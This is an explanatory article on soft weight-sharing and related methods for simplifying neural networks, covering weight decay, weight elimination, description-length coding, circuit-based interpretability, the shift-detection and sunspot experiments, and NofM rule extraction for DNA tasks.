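# Soft Weight-Sharing and Other Ways of Simplifying Neural Networks for Inspection

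## What it means to simplify a network, and to inspect one

Soft weight-sharing trains a neural network so that its numerical settings, called weights, cluster around a few values. Nowlan and Hinton (1992) proposed it in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* to improve predictions on new data. Other methods simplify the weights by removing most of the connections or by searching for the network that takes the fewest bits to describe. Engineers have mostly used these methods to improve accuracy or shrink files, but simplification also appeals to people who want to know how a network arrives at its output. For that reason, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with most weights at zero. Whether a simpler network is easier to understand depends on what "simpler" and "understand" mean.

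### Weights, training and overfitting

A neural network consists of units and the connections between them, and each connection carries a weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, writes a small network of this kind as

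hⱼ = tanh( Σₖ wⱼₖ xₖ + θⱼ )  and  yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ + θᵢ

Here the x's are the inputs, the h's are the outputs of the middle or "hidden" units, the y's are the outputs of the whole network, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each layer has its own weights w and biases θ.

A training program sets the network's weights. It compares the network's outputs with the correct ones on a set of examples, sums the squared differences to get the training error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers this error. It repeats this many times.

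The goal of training a network is generalisation, which means good performance on cases outside the training set. A network can have a low training error and still generalise poorly because of overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training examples. Nowlan and Hinton give an example in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. Their network had 101 weights and 100 training examples. Each example was a random string of ten bits followed by the same string shifted one place, with the end bit wrapping round, and the correct output was +1 for a left shift and −1 for a right shift. After ordinary training, the network got all the training examples right and, on average over ten runs, 67.3% of the test examples. Guessing would have got about half.

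A network with many weights does not necessarily overfit. O'Neill (2020), in *An Overview of Neural Network Compression*, reviews evidence that very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones. As a network grows, its error on test data can fall, rise, and then fall again below its first minimum, a pattern called double descent. The argument that simpler networks generalise better is therefore strongest when labelled data are scarce, the situation Nowlan and Hinton had in mind.

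### Putting a price on complexity

The usual remedy for overfitting is to change what training minimises:

cost = data misfit + λ × complexity

The data misfit is the training error. The second term is a complexity penalty, and the number λ sets how much extra misfit to accept for a simpler set of weights. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ makes the data hardly matter. The standard way to choose λ, as Nowlan and Hinton describe it, is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best results on a validation set, which contains examples held back from training.

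Perhaps the simplest measure of complexity is the sum of the squared weights. Its slope with respect to any one weight is proportional to that weight, so the penalty shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction at every training step, which is why the method is called weight decay. If a weight matters to the training error, it settles where the penalty balances the error gradient. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it, because the penalty's pull weakens as the weight gets smaller. Methods that need weights of exactly zero have to use another technique.

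Squaring the weights may look like an arbitrary choice, but it corresponds to a definite assumption about them. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one expects each weight to come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². Such an assumption is a prior. If the weights are independent, the probability density of the whole set is the product of the separate densities, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

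−log p(w₁, …, wₙ) = (1/2σ²) Σ wᵢ² + (n/2) log(2πσ²)

With σ fixed, the last term is the same for every set of weights, so it doesn't affect training, and only the penalty on squared weights remains. MacKay writes that penalty as (α/2) Σ wᵢ², which gives the prior a variance of 1/α. He also assumes that the data scatter around the network's outputs with Gaussian noise of variance 1/β, so that β/2 times the summed squared errors is, up to a constant, the negative log probability of the data. Minimising the total cost then means finding the most probable weights given the data. The λ in the general formula becomes α/β, the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so the penalty should be heavier when the data are noisier.

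Any probability distribution over weights can also be turned into a penalty by taking its negative logarithm. A researcher who expects the weights to fall into groups can therefore express that expectation as a distribution and train with the resulting penalty. Nowlan and Hinton did this with a mixture of several Gaussians whose centres move during training.

### Counting bits

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derive the same cost function from coding theory. They start from Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. In their setup, a sender has both the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a network and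 then, for each example, the difference between the network's output and the correct one. The receiver runs the network and adds these differences to its outputs, which recovers the correct outputs exactly. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message.

If sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on a probability p for each possible value, sending a value takes −log₂ p bits, so a value with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a value with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Hinton and van Camp apply this to weights rounded to a fine, fixed step, with a Gaussian as the agreed distribution. Sending a weight w then takes a constant plus w²/2σ² (in units of about 1.44 bits), and the second term is again the weight-decay penalty. They call this version crude. It fixes the Gaussian's spread, σ, in advance and uses the same precision for every weight, although a network may work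 just as well with rough values for some of them.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights. Stored separately at 32 bits each, they take 32,000 bits. If the weights have only four different values, two bits are enough to identify each weight's value. The list then takes 2,000 bits and the four values take another 4 × 32 = 128, for a total of 2,128. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) gives the general compression factor as nb / (n log₂ k + kb), for n connections of b bits each and k shared values. In this example, the factor is about 15.

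Suppose instead that 990 of the weights are exactly zero and the other ten are free to take any 32-bit value. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000, and it takes about 78 bits to single out one of them. The ten values take 320 bits, so the total is about 398. (Ten separate addresses of ten bits would take 100 bits. The saving comes from the fact that the order of the addresses carries no information.)

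So far the network with few connections looks simpler by every measure, but after a small change to the four-value network, the measures no longer agree. Suppose one of its four values, say 0.5, occurs on 970 connections and each of the other three on ten. By the −log₂ p rule, each weight of 0.5 then takes about 0.04 bits and each of the other weights about 6.6 bits. The list takes about 242 bits and the whole description about 370, leaving out the small number of bits needed to specify the probabilities.

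| Network | Distinct nonzero values | Connections to trace | Bits for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Four values, equally common | 4 | 1,000 | 2,128 |
| Four values, one of them on 970 connections | 4 | 1,000 | about 370 |
| Ten nonzero weights | up to 10 | 10 | about 398 |

The third network has a shorter description than the fourth but a hundred times as many connections. Few distinct values, few connections and a short description are different properties, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the others. Hinton and van Camp list limiting the connections, forcing groups of weights to be identical, and rounding all weights to coded values as separate ways of limiting information. O'Neill's survey also treats weight sharing separately from pruning, which is the removal of weights or units. Engineers have many competing rules for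 pruning.

The table also counts only the bits needed to send the weights, whereas the full description length includes the bits needed to correct the network's errors. A network with every weight at zero takes almost no bits to transmit, but the corrections then have to specify the target outputs without any help from the network. If the ten-connection network's errors took 1,730 more bits to correct than those of the network with four equally common values, the savings on its weights would be cancelled out.

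### What a person can find out

A computation with many connections is hard to follow by hand. A reader of the clustered network has only four numbers to remember but must still trace 1,000 connections to see what an output depends on. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that simplicity alone is not enough, since nobody could work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules.

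There is no agreed measure of success in making networks interpretable, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a widely used distinction between transparency of the entire model, of its individual components, and of the training algorithm. The first, called simulatability, requires that a person be able to take in the whole model at once and calculate its output, as is possible with a shallow decision tree. Language models cannot meet that standard, and for any sizeable network it is more useful to ask three narrower questions: whether a person can say what a part of the network does, whether they can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and whether their account matches what the network computes.

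The part being inspected may be as small as one weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) use ablation, which means switching off a weight or unit and seeing what changes. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions shift most, and have a language model write a short description of those places. They accept the description only if it also holds on text that wasn't used to write it. They acknowledge that this shows *when* a weight matters but doesn't fully explain what it does.

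Even that much is hard to get in most networks. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units, so that each unit takes part in several. For example, two units can hold three concepts if each concept is a direction in the plane of their two outputs, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Later units can distinguish the concepts as long as only one is present at a time. But at least one of the two units responds to all three, and no short phrase describes it. In a dense network, one with almost no weights at zero, the same would be true of a great many units and of the weights between them. Gao and colleagues expect less superposition in a weight-sparse network, one with most weights at exactly zero, because a unit with only a few connections has few other units to spread a concept across.

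Researchers also look for larger parts called circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues count each nonzero weight as a connection and take a circuit with fewer connections to be easier to understand, though they call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it by freezing each unit at its average value over the training text. This disrupts the network less than setting units to zero, because later units never normally receive a zero from a unit that outputs about 5. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour if the behaviour survives this test, and it is also necessary if ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour.

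Prediction is a separate and in some ways more practical test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses it to evaluate the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer tries to predict the model's output on a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation, and a good explanation should raise the success rate. An account of a circuit can be tested in the same way. Gao and colleagues worked out that one of their models tracks the depth of nested lists by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes, and found that it did.

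Predicting a network's outputs correctly does not settle the third question. A calculator can test whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit or by dividing it by two, and someone who is wrong about which method it uses will still predict its answers correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. Inspecting weights calls for the second, stricter sense, in which faithfulness is the degree to which an extracted circuit works the way the whole network does, beyond giving the same answers on the test task. Even this does not guarantee understanding, since a complete printout of the weights is perfectly faithful but unreadable.

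*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful to the computations that produced the output. It also notes that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Ablation can also fail to show that a circuit is incomplete. If two units outside the circuit normally cancel each other, freezing both leaves the output unchanged, and the circuit passes the test although it omits something the network does. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect measure and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. In this stricter test, the experimenter swaps internal values between inputs that the proposed account treats as equivalent and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same.

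## Soft weight-sharing: Nowlan and Hinton's method and its tests

Nowlan and Hinton developed soft weight-sharing for tasks with little labelled data, where a large network easily overfits. One existing remedy, weight decay, shrinks every weight, including the large ones that the network needs. Another, hand-coded weight-sharing, forces chosen groups of weights to be equal, so the designer must know in advance which weights belong together.

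Weight decay pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so it acts forty times as strongly on a weight of 4 as on a weight of 0.1, and a weight that ought to be 4 settles somewhat lower. Nowlan and Hinton add that its underlying assumption, that the weights follow a single Gaussian centred at zero, is hard to justify in theory for a network with several layers. The case for weight decay was mostly empirical. Hinton had shown in 1987 that it greatly improved generalisation on a very difficult task.

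Hand-coded sharing relies on knowledge of the task. A word sounds much the same whether it comes early or late in a recording, so the designer of a speech network can apply one set of weights to every stretch of time. Far fewer separate weights then have to be learned from the training data. Hinton and van Camp write that this can be very effective when it is based on an analysis of the task's natural symmetries. But Hinton (2013) notes in the lecture slides *The Origin of Variational Bayes* that for most tasks nobody knows beforehand which weights should be the same. In soft weight-sharing, the grouping is learned during training.

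### Two Gaussians centred at zero

The method is easiest to understand by way of a simpler one that only spares the large weights. Nowlan and Hinton replace the single Gaussian prior with a mixture of a narrow Gaussian and a broad one, both centred at zero:

p(w) = a₁ p₁(w) + a₂ p₂(w)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two bell curves. The numbers a₁ and a₂, called mixing proportions, give the share of the weights that each curve accounts for, and they add up to 1. Nothing marks a given weight as belonging to one Gaussian or the other, but Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from Gaussian j. This probability is the Gaussian's responsibility for the weight:

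rⱼ(w) = aⱼ pⱼ(w) / Σₖ aₖ pₖ(w)

Suppose the proportions are equal and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 2. The narrow Gaussian then has about 95% of the responsibility for a weight of 0.05 and practically none for a weight of 3. The penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the prior, has a slope of about 4.7 at the small weight and 0.75 at the large one. Weight decay would pull sixty times as hard on the large weight as on the small one, but this mixture pulls harder on the small one. Small weights therefore collapse towards zero while large ones stay close to the values that fit the data.

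David Rumelhart had proposed a penalty with a very similar effect in 1987. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, describe the method in detail. Its penalty is

λ Σᵢ (wᵢ/w₀)² / (1 + (wᵢ/w₀)²)

where w₀ sets the scale that separates small weights from large ones. With w₀ = 1, a weight of 0.1 costs about 0.01 (times λ), a weight of 4 costs 0.94 and a weight of 8 costs 0.98. Well above the scale the cost hardly rises any further, so the sum roughly counts the large weights. If two connections bring a unit the same signal and their weights must add up to 4, one weight of 4 costs 0.94 and two weights of 2 cost 1.6, so it is cheaper to eliminate one connection. If they need to add up to only 0.5, two weights of 0.25 are cheaper than one of 0.5, and both connections survive. With a very large w₀, the method turns back into weight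 decay.

Weigend and colleagues also interpret this penalty as a prior, approximately a mixture of a uniform distribution for the weights that matter and a bump around zero for the weights that reflect only noise. This is close to Nowlan and Hinton's two-Gaussian mixture when the broad Gaussian becomes flat. However, weight elimination is sensitive to λ. Too large a value drives every weight to zero, and a value that is right late in training may be wrong at the start. Weigend and colleagues therefore start with λ = 0 and adjust it after each pass through the data, usually raising it slightly but cutting it by a tenth if the training error gets clearly worse.

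### Clusters that move during training

A prior centred at zero can empty out unneeded connections, but it does nothing to make a weight of 3.0 and a weight of 3.2 more alike. For that, the Gaussians need centres of their own. In the full method, Gaussian j has a mean μⱼ, a standard deviation σⱼ and a proportion aⱼ, and training adjusts all of these together with the weights. Leaving out a normalising term for the errors, the cost is

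C = (1/2s²) Σₙ (yₙ − tₙ)² − Σᵢ log Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

The first sum is over the training cases, and the second is over the weights. For training case n, yₙ is the network's output and tₙ is the correct output. The error variance s² takes the place of λ in the general formula, and Nowlan and Hinton also learn it during training.

To see how the penalty moves a weight, differentiate it. The slope of each bell curve pⱼ at w is −pⱼ(w)(w − μⱼ)/σⱼ², and differentiating the logarithm divides the sum of these slopes, each times its aⱼ, by the total density. What remains in front of each term is the responsibility:

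∂C/∂wᵢ = (1/s²) Σₙ (yₙ − tₙ) ∂yₙ/∂wᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ(wᵢ)(wᵢ − μⱼ)/σⱼ²

The first part is the usual error gradient. In the second part, each Gaussian pulls the weight towards its own centre. The pull is stronger when the Gaussian has more responsibility for the weight, when the weight is farther from the centre, and when the Gaussian's variance is smaller. With a single Gaussian at zero, the responsibility is always 1 and the second part reduces to w/σ², which is weight decay.

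Take two clusters with equal proportions, one at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a weight of 0.8. The density of the broad cluster at 0.8 is about 0.22 and that of the narrow one about 0.54. Dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.29 and 0.71. The penalty's gradient is then

0.29 × (0.8 − 0)/0.25 + 0.71 × (0.8 − 1)/0.01 ≈ 0.9 − 14.2 ≈ −13.2

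where the last figure comes from the unrounded responsibilities. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the weight goes up, towards 1. To hold it at 0.8, the training data would have to supply an error gradient of +13.2. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight | Responsibility of the cluster at 0 | Responsibility of the cluster at 1 | Penalty gradient | Direction of movement |
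|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 | +2.0 | towards 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.13 | −1.4 | towards 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −13.2 | towards 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −4.7 | towards 1 |

At 0.70 the weight most probably came from the cluster at 0, yet it moves towards 1, because the narrow cluster pulls 25 times as strongly per unit of distance. The dividing point is about 0.68. The penalty alone would bring any weight above that point to rest very close to 1, but the data can still hold the weight somewhere else. The sharing is therefore "soft", meaning that the weights in a cluster become similar but need not be identical.

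Each weight also pulls a cluster's centre towards itself, exactly as hard as the cluster pulls the weight, so the centre settles among the weights for which the cluster has most of the responsibility. If those weights lie, on average, within one standard deviation of the centre, the cluster narrows and pulls them in harder. Nowlan and Hinton expect the division of weights among clusters to be very soft when the Gaussians all start broad. The grouping then becomes firmer as the network learns its task, so the errors on the training cases influence which weights end up together.

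Two of the learned quantities need some care. A standard deviation must be positive, and an ordinary gradient step could take it below zero. The program therefore adjusts log σⱼ, which may take any value. Lowering the logarithm by 0.1 multiplies σⱼ by about 0.9 however small it already is, so the spread cannot become negative and is less likely to shrink too fast. The mixing proportions must be positive and add up to 1. For these the program adjusts unrestricted numbers zⱼ and converts them with a softmax:

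aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the proportions add up to 1. The penalty's gradient moves each proportion towards its cluster's average responsibility over all the weights. If a cluster accounts for hardly any weights, its proportion can therefore shrink towards zero, and training can end with fewer clusters than it began with.

Hinton describes two ways to run the optimisation. One alternates between adjusting the weights under the current mixture and refitting the mixture to the current weights. The other, which he and Nowlan used, adjusts the weights and the mixture together by conjugate gradient descent, a method that computes each new search direction partly from earlier ones.

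### Shift detection

Nowlan and Hinton first tested the method on the shift-detection task, in which the network receives a ten-bit string and a copy shifted by one place and must output the direction of the shift. They chose this task because solutions that generalise well contain many repeated weights. For instance, a network can compare each bit of the original with the neighbouring bit of the copy, using the same weights at all ten positions.

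Nowlan and Hinton generated 2,400 cases at random and used 100 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,300 for testing. Only 2,048 different cases are possible (1,024 strings and two directions), so the training set covers less than 5% of them. They kept it this small to study conditions in which a complexity penalty should matter most. Because they drew the cases at random, about one test case in twenty should also occur in the training set, which slightly raises every method's score.

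Nowlan and Hinton trained ten networks with each method, using the same ten sets of starting weights for every method. Neither plain training nor early stopping used a penalty, but early stopping ended training according to the error on the validation set.

| Training method | Test cases correct (%) | Training cases correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.3 ± 5.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Early stopping | 83.5 ± 5.1 | 98.8 ± 1.1 |
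| Weight elimination | 89.8 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 5 Gaussians | 95.6 ± 2.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Soft weight-sharing, 10 Gaussians | 97.1 ± 2.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

Soft weight-sharing with ten Gaussians had an error rate of 2.9% on the test cases, compared with 10.2% for weight elimination. This difference is far too large for differences in starting weights to explain. The advantage of ten Gaussians over five is less certain because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The runs appear to share a single training set of 100 cases, so the ± figures do not measure how much the results would vary with a different training set.

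In the comparison with weight elimination, Nowlan and Hinton kept that method's penalty strength, λ, fixed at a value chosen by cross-validation, whereas Weigend and colleagues recommend changing it during training. Soft weight-sharing learned its own trade-off between fitting the data and reducing the penalty, so some of the gap between the two methods could come from this difference and not from the clusters.

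The learned mixture does, however, suggest a reason for the gap. In a typical solution, five of the ten Gaussians formed distinct peaks, three were so broad that they only raised the level of the whole curve, and two had disappeared because their proportions had gone to zero. No important Gaussian was centred at zero. Weight elimination assumes that many weights are superfluous, and Nowlan and Hinton conclude that this assumption did not suit their problem and network. The network needed most of its weights, but many of them could have the same value.

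The network's wiring complicates that conclusion. The network had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output. Fully connected, it would have had 210 connections and 11 biases, but it had only 101 weights. The conference paper does not describe which connections were missing. If Nowlan and Hinton had left out unnecessary connections by hand, it is less surprising that training produced no large group of weights near zero. They may also have built some of the task's repeated structure into the wiring.

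### Sunspots

Shift detection was an artificial problem that suited the method. Sunspot prediction was a more neutral test, since statisticians and neural network researchers had already used it to compare forecasting methods. The task is to predict a year's average number of sunspots from the averages of the previous twelve years. The whole series has fewer than 400 points and, as Hinton remarks, there is no obvious way to get more, so a method that needs a lot of computation is worth using if it makes better predictions.

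Nowlan and Hinton used the same network as Weigend, Huberman and Rumelhart had in 1990, with 12 inputs, 8 hidden units and one linear output. They trained it on the years 1700 to 1920 and tested it on 1921 to 1955. They measured error by the average relative variance, the mean squared error divided by the variance of the series. Always predicting the average would score about 1, and perfect prediction would score 0.

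Nowlan and Hinton compared their results with published figures for other models, including a threshold autoregression, a statistical model that switches between two linear formulas, and a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond to inputs near particular points. In *On Design and Evaluation of Tapped-Delay Neural Network Architectures*, Svarer, Hansen and Larsen (1993) later ran the same benchmark on networks after pruning most of their connections. They also reported errors for 1956 to 1979, and the table combines the two sets of results.

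| Model | Free parameters | Error, 1921–1955 | Error, 1956–1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear unit | 13 | 0.130 | 0.37 |
| Fully connected network with weight decay | 113 | 0.104 ± 0.005 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| Threshold autoregression | 16 | 0.097 | 0.28 |
| Radial basis function network | not given | 0.092 | not given |
| Weight elimination | 43 | 0.086 | 0.35 |
| Pruned networks | 12–16 | 0.082 ± 0.007 | 0.35 ± 0.05 |
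| Soft weight-sharing, 3 Gaussians | 113, plus 8 for the mixture | 0.077 ± 0.0029 | not given |
| Soft weight-sharing, 8 Gaussians | 113, plus 23 for the mixture | 0.072 ± 0.0022 | not given |

The error with eight Gaussians is about 16% lower than with weight elimination. Nowlan and Hinton ran each version of their own method ten times but had only one result for each competing method, and they acknowledge that this makes the statistical significance of the differences hard to judge. They do find a significant difference between their own two versions, but the ± figures show only how the result varies with the starting weights. The test consists of 35 particular years, and an unusual solar cycle could change the ranking.

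The years after 1955 were unusual. Svarer and colleagues point out that sunspot activity became much more variable after about 1960, and their pruned networks had about four times as much error in the later period as in the earlier one. The old threshold autoregression had the lowest error of the models they list. Nowlan and Hinton's conference paper reports results only up to 1955, so it does not show whether soft weight-sharing would have kept its lead once sunspot activity became more variable.

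Predicting several years ahead is a harder test because the program feeds each prediction back into the network as if it were an observed value, so errors can build up. Weigend and colleagues report that a network trained with weight elimination had half the error of the threshold autoregression on this test. According to Hinton, the network with soft weight-sharing had the lowest errors of all.

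Nowlan and Hinton also claim that their method generalises better than weight decay, although neither of their two comparisons includes a network trained with weight decay. The table's fully connected network with weight decay did much worse, but Svarer and colleagues used that penalty to stabilise the calculations and prepare the network for pruning, so the penalty's strength may not have been the best for prediction.

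An informal re-run is evidence against a large advantage. In cybertronai's *Sunspots time-series prediction with soft weight-sharing*, five networks trained with a mixture penalty had a mean squared error of 0.00420 on the years 1921 to 1955, against 0.00422 with weight decay and 0.00432 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is about a fifth of the variation between runs. The re-run differed from the original experiment in that it used 16 hidden units instead of 8, trained the networks by a different method, and kept one of the five Gaussians fixed at zero. The networks barely overfitted even without a penalty, so neither penalty could improve them much.

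The mixture penalty did cluster the weights in the re-run. In one of the networks, about 100 of the 208 weights gathered near 0, about 50 near 0.27 and about 15 near −0.70. With weight decay, they formed a single hump around 0. The fixed Gaussian must account for some of the cluster at 0, but the one at 0.27 emerged during training. Weights can therefore cluster without predictions improving, so test accuracy can't be used to tell whether the clustering has worked.

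In Nowlan and Hinton's own sunspot network, the learned mixture of eight Gaussians came close to a narrow and a broad Gaussian, both centred at zero, which is the prior of the simpler method. They suggest that this is why weight elimination does fairly well on sunspots. The result also supports learning the mixture, because the same procedure produced a very different distribution, with separate peaks, in shift detection, and neither distribution was specified in advance.

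The shift network had groups of weights with similar values, but few weights that a person inspecting it could ignore. The sunspot network had many weights close to zero, and the rest were spread out under a broad Gaussian that did little to make them alike. Soft weight-sharing therefore does not reliably produce a network with a handful of distinct values, and the result depends on the task and the wiring.

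### Free parameters and wasted precision

A mixture of ten Gaussians has ten means, ten standard deviations and nine free proportions, since the tenth follows from the others. The shift network therefore had 29 adjustable mixture parameters in addition to its 101 weights, and was trained on only 100 cases. The cost function penalises improbable weights but not improbable or complicated mixtures.

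Pearlmutter (1994) parodies this omission in *Simplifying Neural Network Soft Weight-sharing Measures by Soft Weight-measure Soft Weight Sharing*, a one-page piece for a journal's humour section. He complains that Nowlan and Hinton "disregard the issue of regularization of the regularizer itself", and proposes training a collection of networks to learn which mixtures are probable. The distribution of mixtures would then need a penalty too, which he leaves to a future paper.

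As the joke implies, treating all mixture parameters as equally likely is also an assumption. Hinton and van Camp note that if sender and receiver agreed on a prior over these parameters, the description length would include the bits needed to send them, but in practice they ignore those bits. At 32 bits each, the 29 parameters would take 928 bits, compared with 3,232 bits for 101 unclustered weights. That would offset a substantial part of any reduction in description length for so small a network, but would be negligible for one with a million weights.

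The test results do not depend on this accounting, since they come from cases outside the training set. On sunspots, the version with more mixture parameters did better. Free mixture parameters can still cause trouble during training. If a Gaussian is centred exactly on one weight, every tenfold reduction in its standard deviation raises the density at that weight tenfold and lowers the cost by about 2.3, so the cost can fall without limit. Optimising log σⱼ keeps the standard deviation positive but does not stop it from shrinking towards zero. The re-run by cybertronai avoids this by keeping the adjustable standard deviations at or above 0.02.

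Hinton thinks the main problem is instead that soft weight-sharing, like the crude coding scheme behind weight decay, uses the same precision for every weight, whether or not the network needs it. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits". Their method gives each weight an adjustable amount of random noise. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to send but makes the outputs less accurate, and training balances the two. Their method can also use the learned mixture, so a weight can be imprecise and still belong to a cluster.

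Nowlan and Hinton wanted better generalisation, not easier inspection, and their experiments measured only prediction error. Weigend and colleagues did claim that weight elimination makes a network easier to interpret. In a network that predicted sunspots, it reduced the hidden units from eight to three. In one that predicted exchange rates, it left only one or two of five hidden units, and because all the inputs had the same scale, the size of the remaining weights showed which inputs mattered.

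Weigend and colleagues did not test the claim with readers, but they did learn something useful from inspecting the network themselves. The weights into the surviving hidden units were so small that the units' outputs stayed between −0.4 and 0.4, where the S-shaped curve is almost a straight line. So they tried a purely linear network, and it predicted about as well. Hinton later tried to interpret the sunspot network trained with soft weight-sharing more closely, and summarised its eight hidden units as four rules.

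## Reading rules from clustered weights

Hinton's four rules summarised a single small network. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a general procedure for turning groups of similar weights into rules. They call it NofM, because its rules have the form "if N of these M conditions hold, then ...". (Their later papers swap the two letters and call it MofN.)

NofM is the last stage of a larger system. First, the program KBANN converts a set of if-then rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network. Each conclusion gets its own unit, with large weights on the links from the rule's conditions and weights near zero on the other links. Training on examples then adjusts the weights, which in effect corrects the rules, and NofM translates the trained network back into rules that an expert can read.

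### From a weighted sum to a count

Suppose every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its bias, which here acts as a threshold. We can describe such a unit by finding every set of inputs whose weights together exceed the bias and writing each set as a rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this the subset method. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra input, so 7 inputs have 128 subsets and 20 inputs have more than a million.

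Equal weights make this search unnecessary. If M links all have the weight w, they contribute w times the number of their inputs that are on, whichever ones those are. With no other links to consider, the unit switches on when that number exceeds the bias divided by w. One counting rule, such as "5 of these 10 conditions", can then replace 252 separate rules that each name five particular conditions.

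Towell and Shavlik illustrate the procedure with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links, from inputs A to G. The links from A, C and F have weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and the other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2. NofM starts with every link in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves a heavy group of three links and a light group of four. The program then replaces each weight with its group's average, 6.1 or 1.1.

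The next step removes groups that cannot affect the outcome. With all four of its inputs on, the light group adds 4.4 to the sum:

| Number of A, C and F that are on | Sum with the light group off | Sum with the light group fully on | Is Z on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | no |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | no |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | yes |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | yes |

The light group never changes the answer, so the program drops it. With a bias of 10.0, the group would have had to stay, because one heavy input and all four light ones would have switched Z on. When this kind of arithmetic does not rule a group out, the program sets the group's input to zero in every training example and drops the group if this never changes whether the unit is on. This test also drops groups that matter only in situations missing from the training examples.

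Averaging weights and dropping groups can shift the point at which a unit switches on, so the program freezes the remaining weights and retrains only the biases. In the example, the bias hardly needs to change, and Z turns on when 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are on) > 10.9. Since 10.9/6.1 is about 1.8, this simplifies to "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". The rule also gives the right answer for the original, unaveraged weights in all 128 input combinations, as long as Z is an on-off switch.

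A unit that keeps two or more groups is harder to simplify. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit has a bias of 10.0, four links of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. It needs three rules: two of the four links, or one of the four and two of the three, or all of the three. If a unit would need more than five rules, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

### Rules for DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested NofM on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start the expression of a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. The starting rules, which came from the biological literature, correctly classified only 50% of the promoter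 and 61% of the splice-junction examples, largely because they classified nearly every example as negative.

On promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network and made significantly fewer errors on test cases than the rules from four other methods. These included the subset method and C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees from examples and converts them into rules. On splice junctions, the extracted rules, the network and C4.5 were statistically indistinguishable.

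Towell and Shavlik note that the DNA problems may suit NofM unusually well and that the method needs testing on a wider range of problems. Promoter activity can begin once enough bonds have formed between the DNA and the protein, whichever bonds they are. This condition may favour counting rules, and the programs that they compared with NofM cannot easily express it.

Rules can be accurate without describing the network they came from, so Towell and Shavlik also measured how often the rules and the network gave the same answer on the training examples. They agreed on 93% of the splice-junction examples and 99% of the promoter examples. When the network was wrong, they agreed on only 31% of the splice-junction examples and 10% of the promoter examples. Promoter recognition has two possible answers, so the rules were right in 90% of the few cases that the network got wrong. Towell and Shavlik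 attribute this to extraction removing links that fit accidents of the training data. This helps an expert who wants good rules, but someone who wants to know why the network makes mistakes would not find the reason in the rules.

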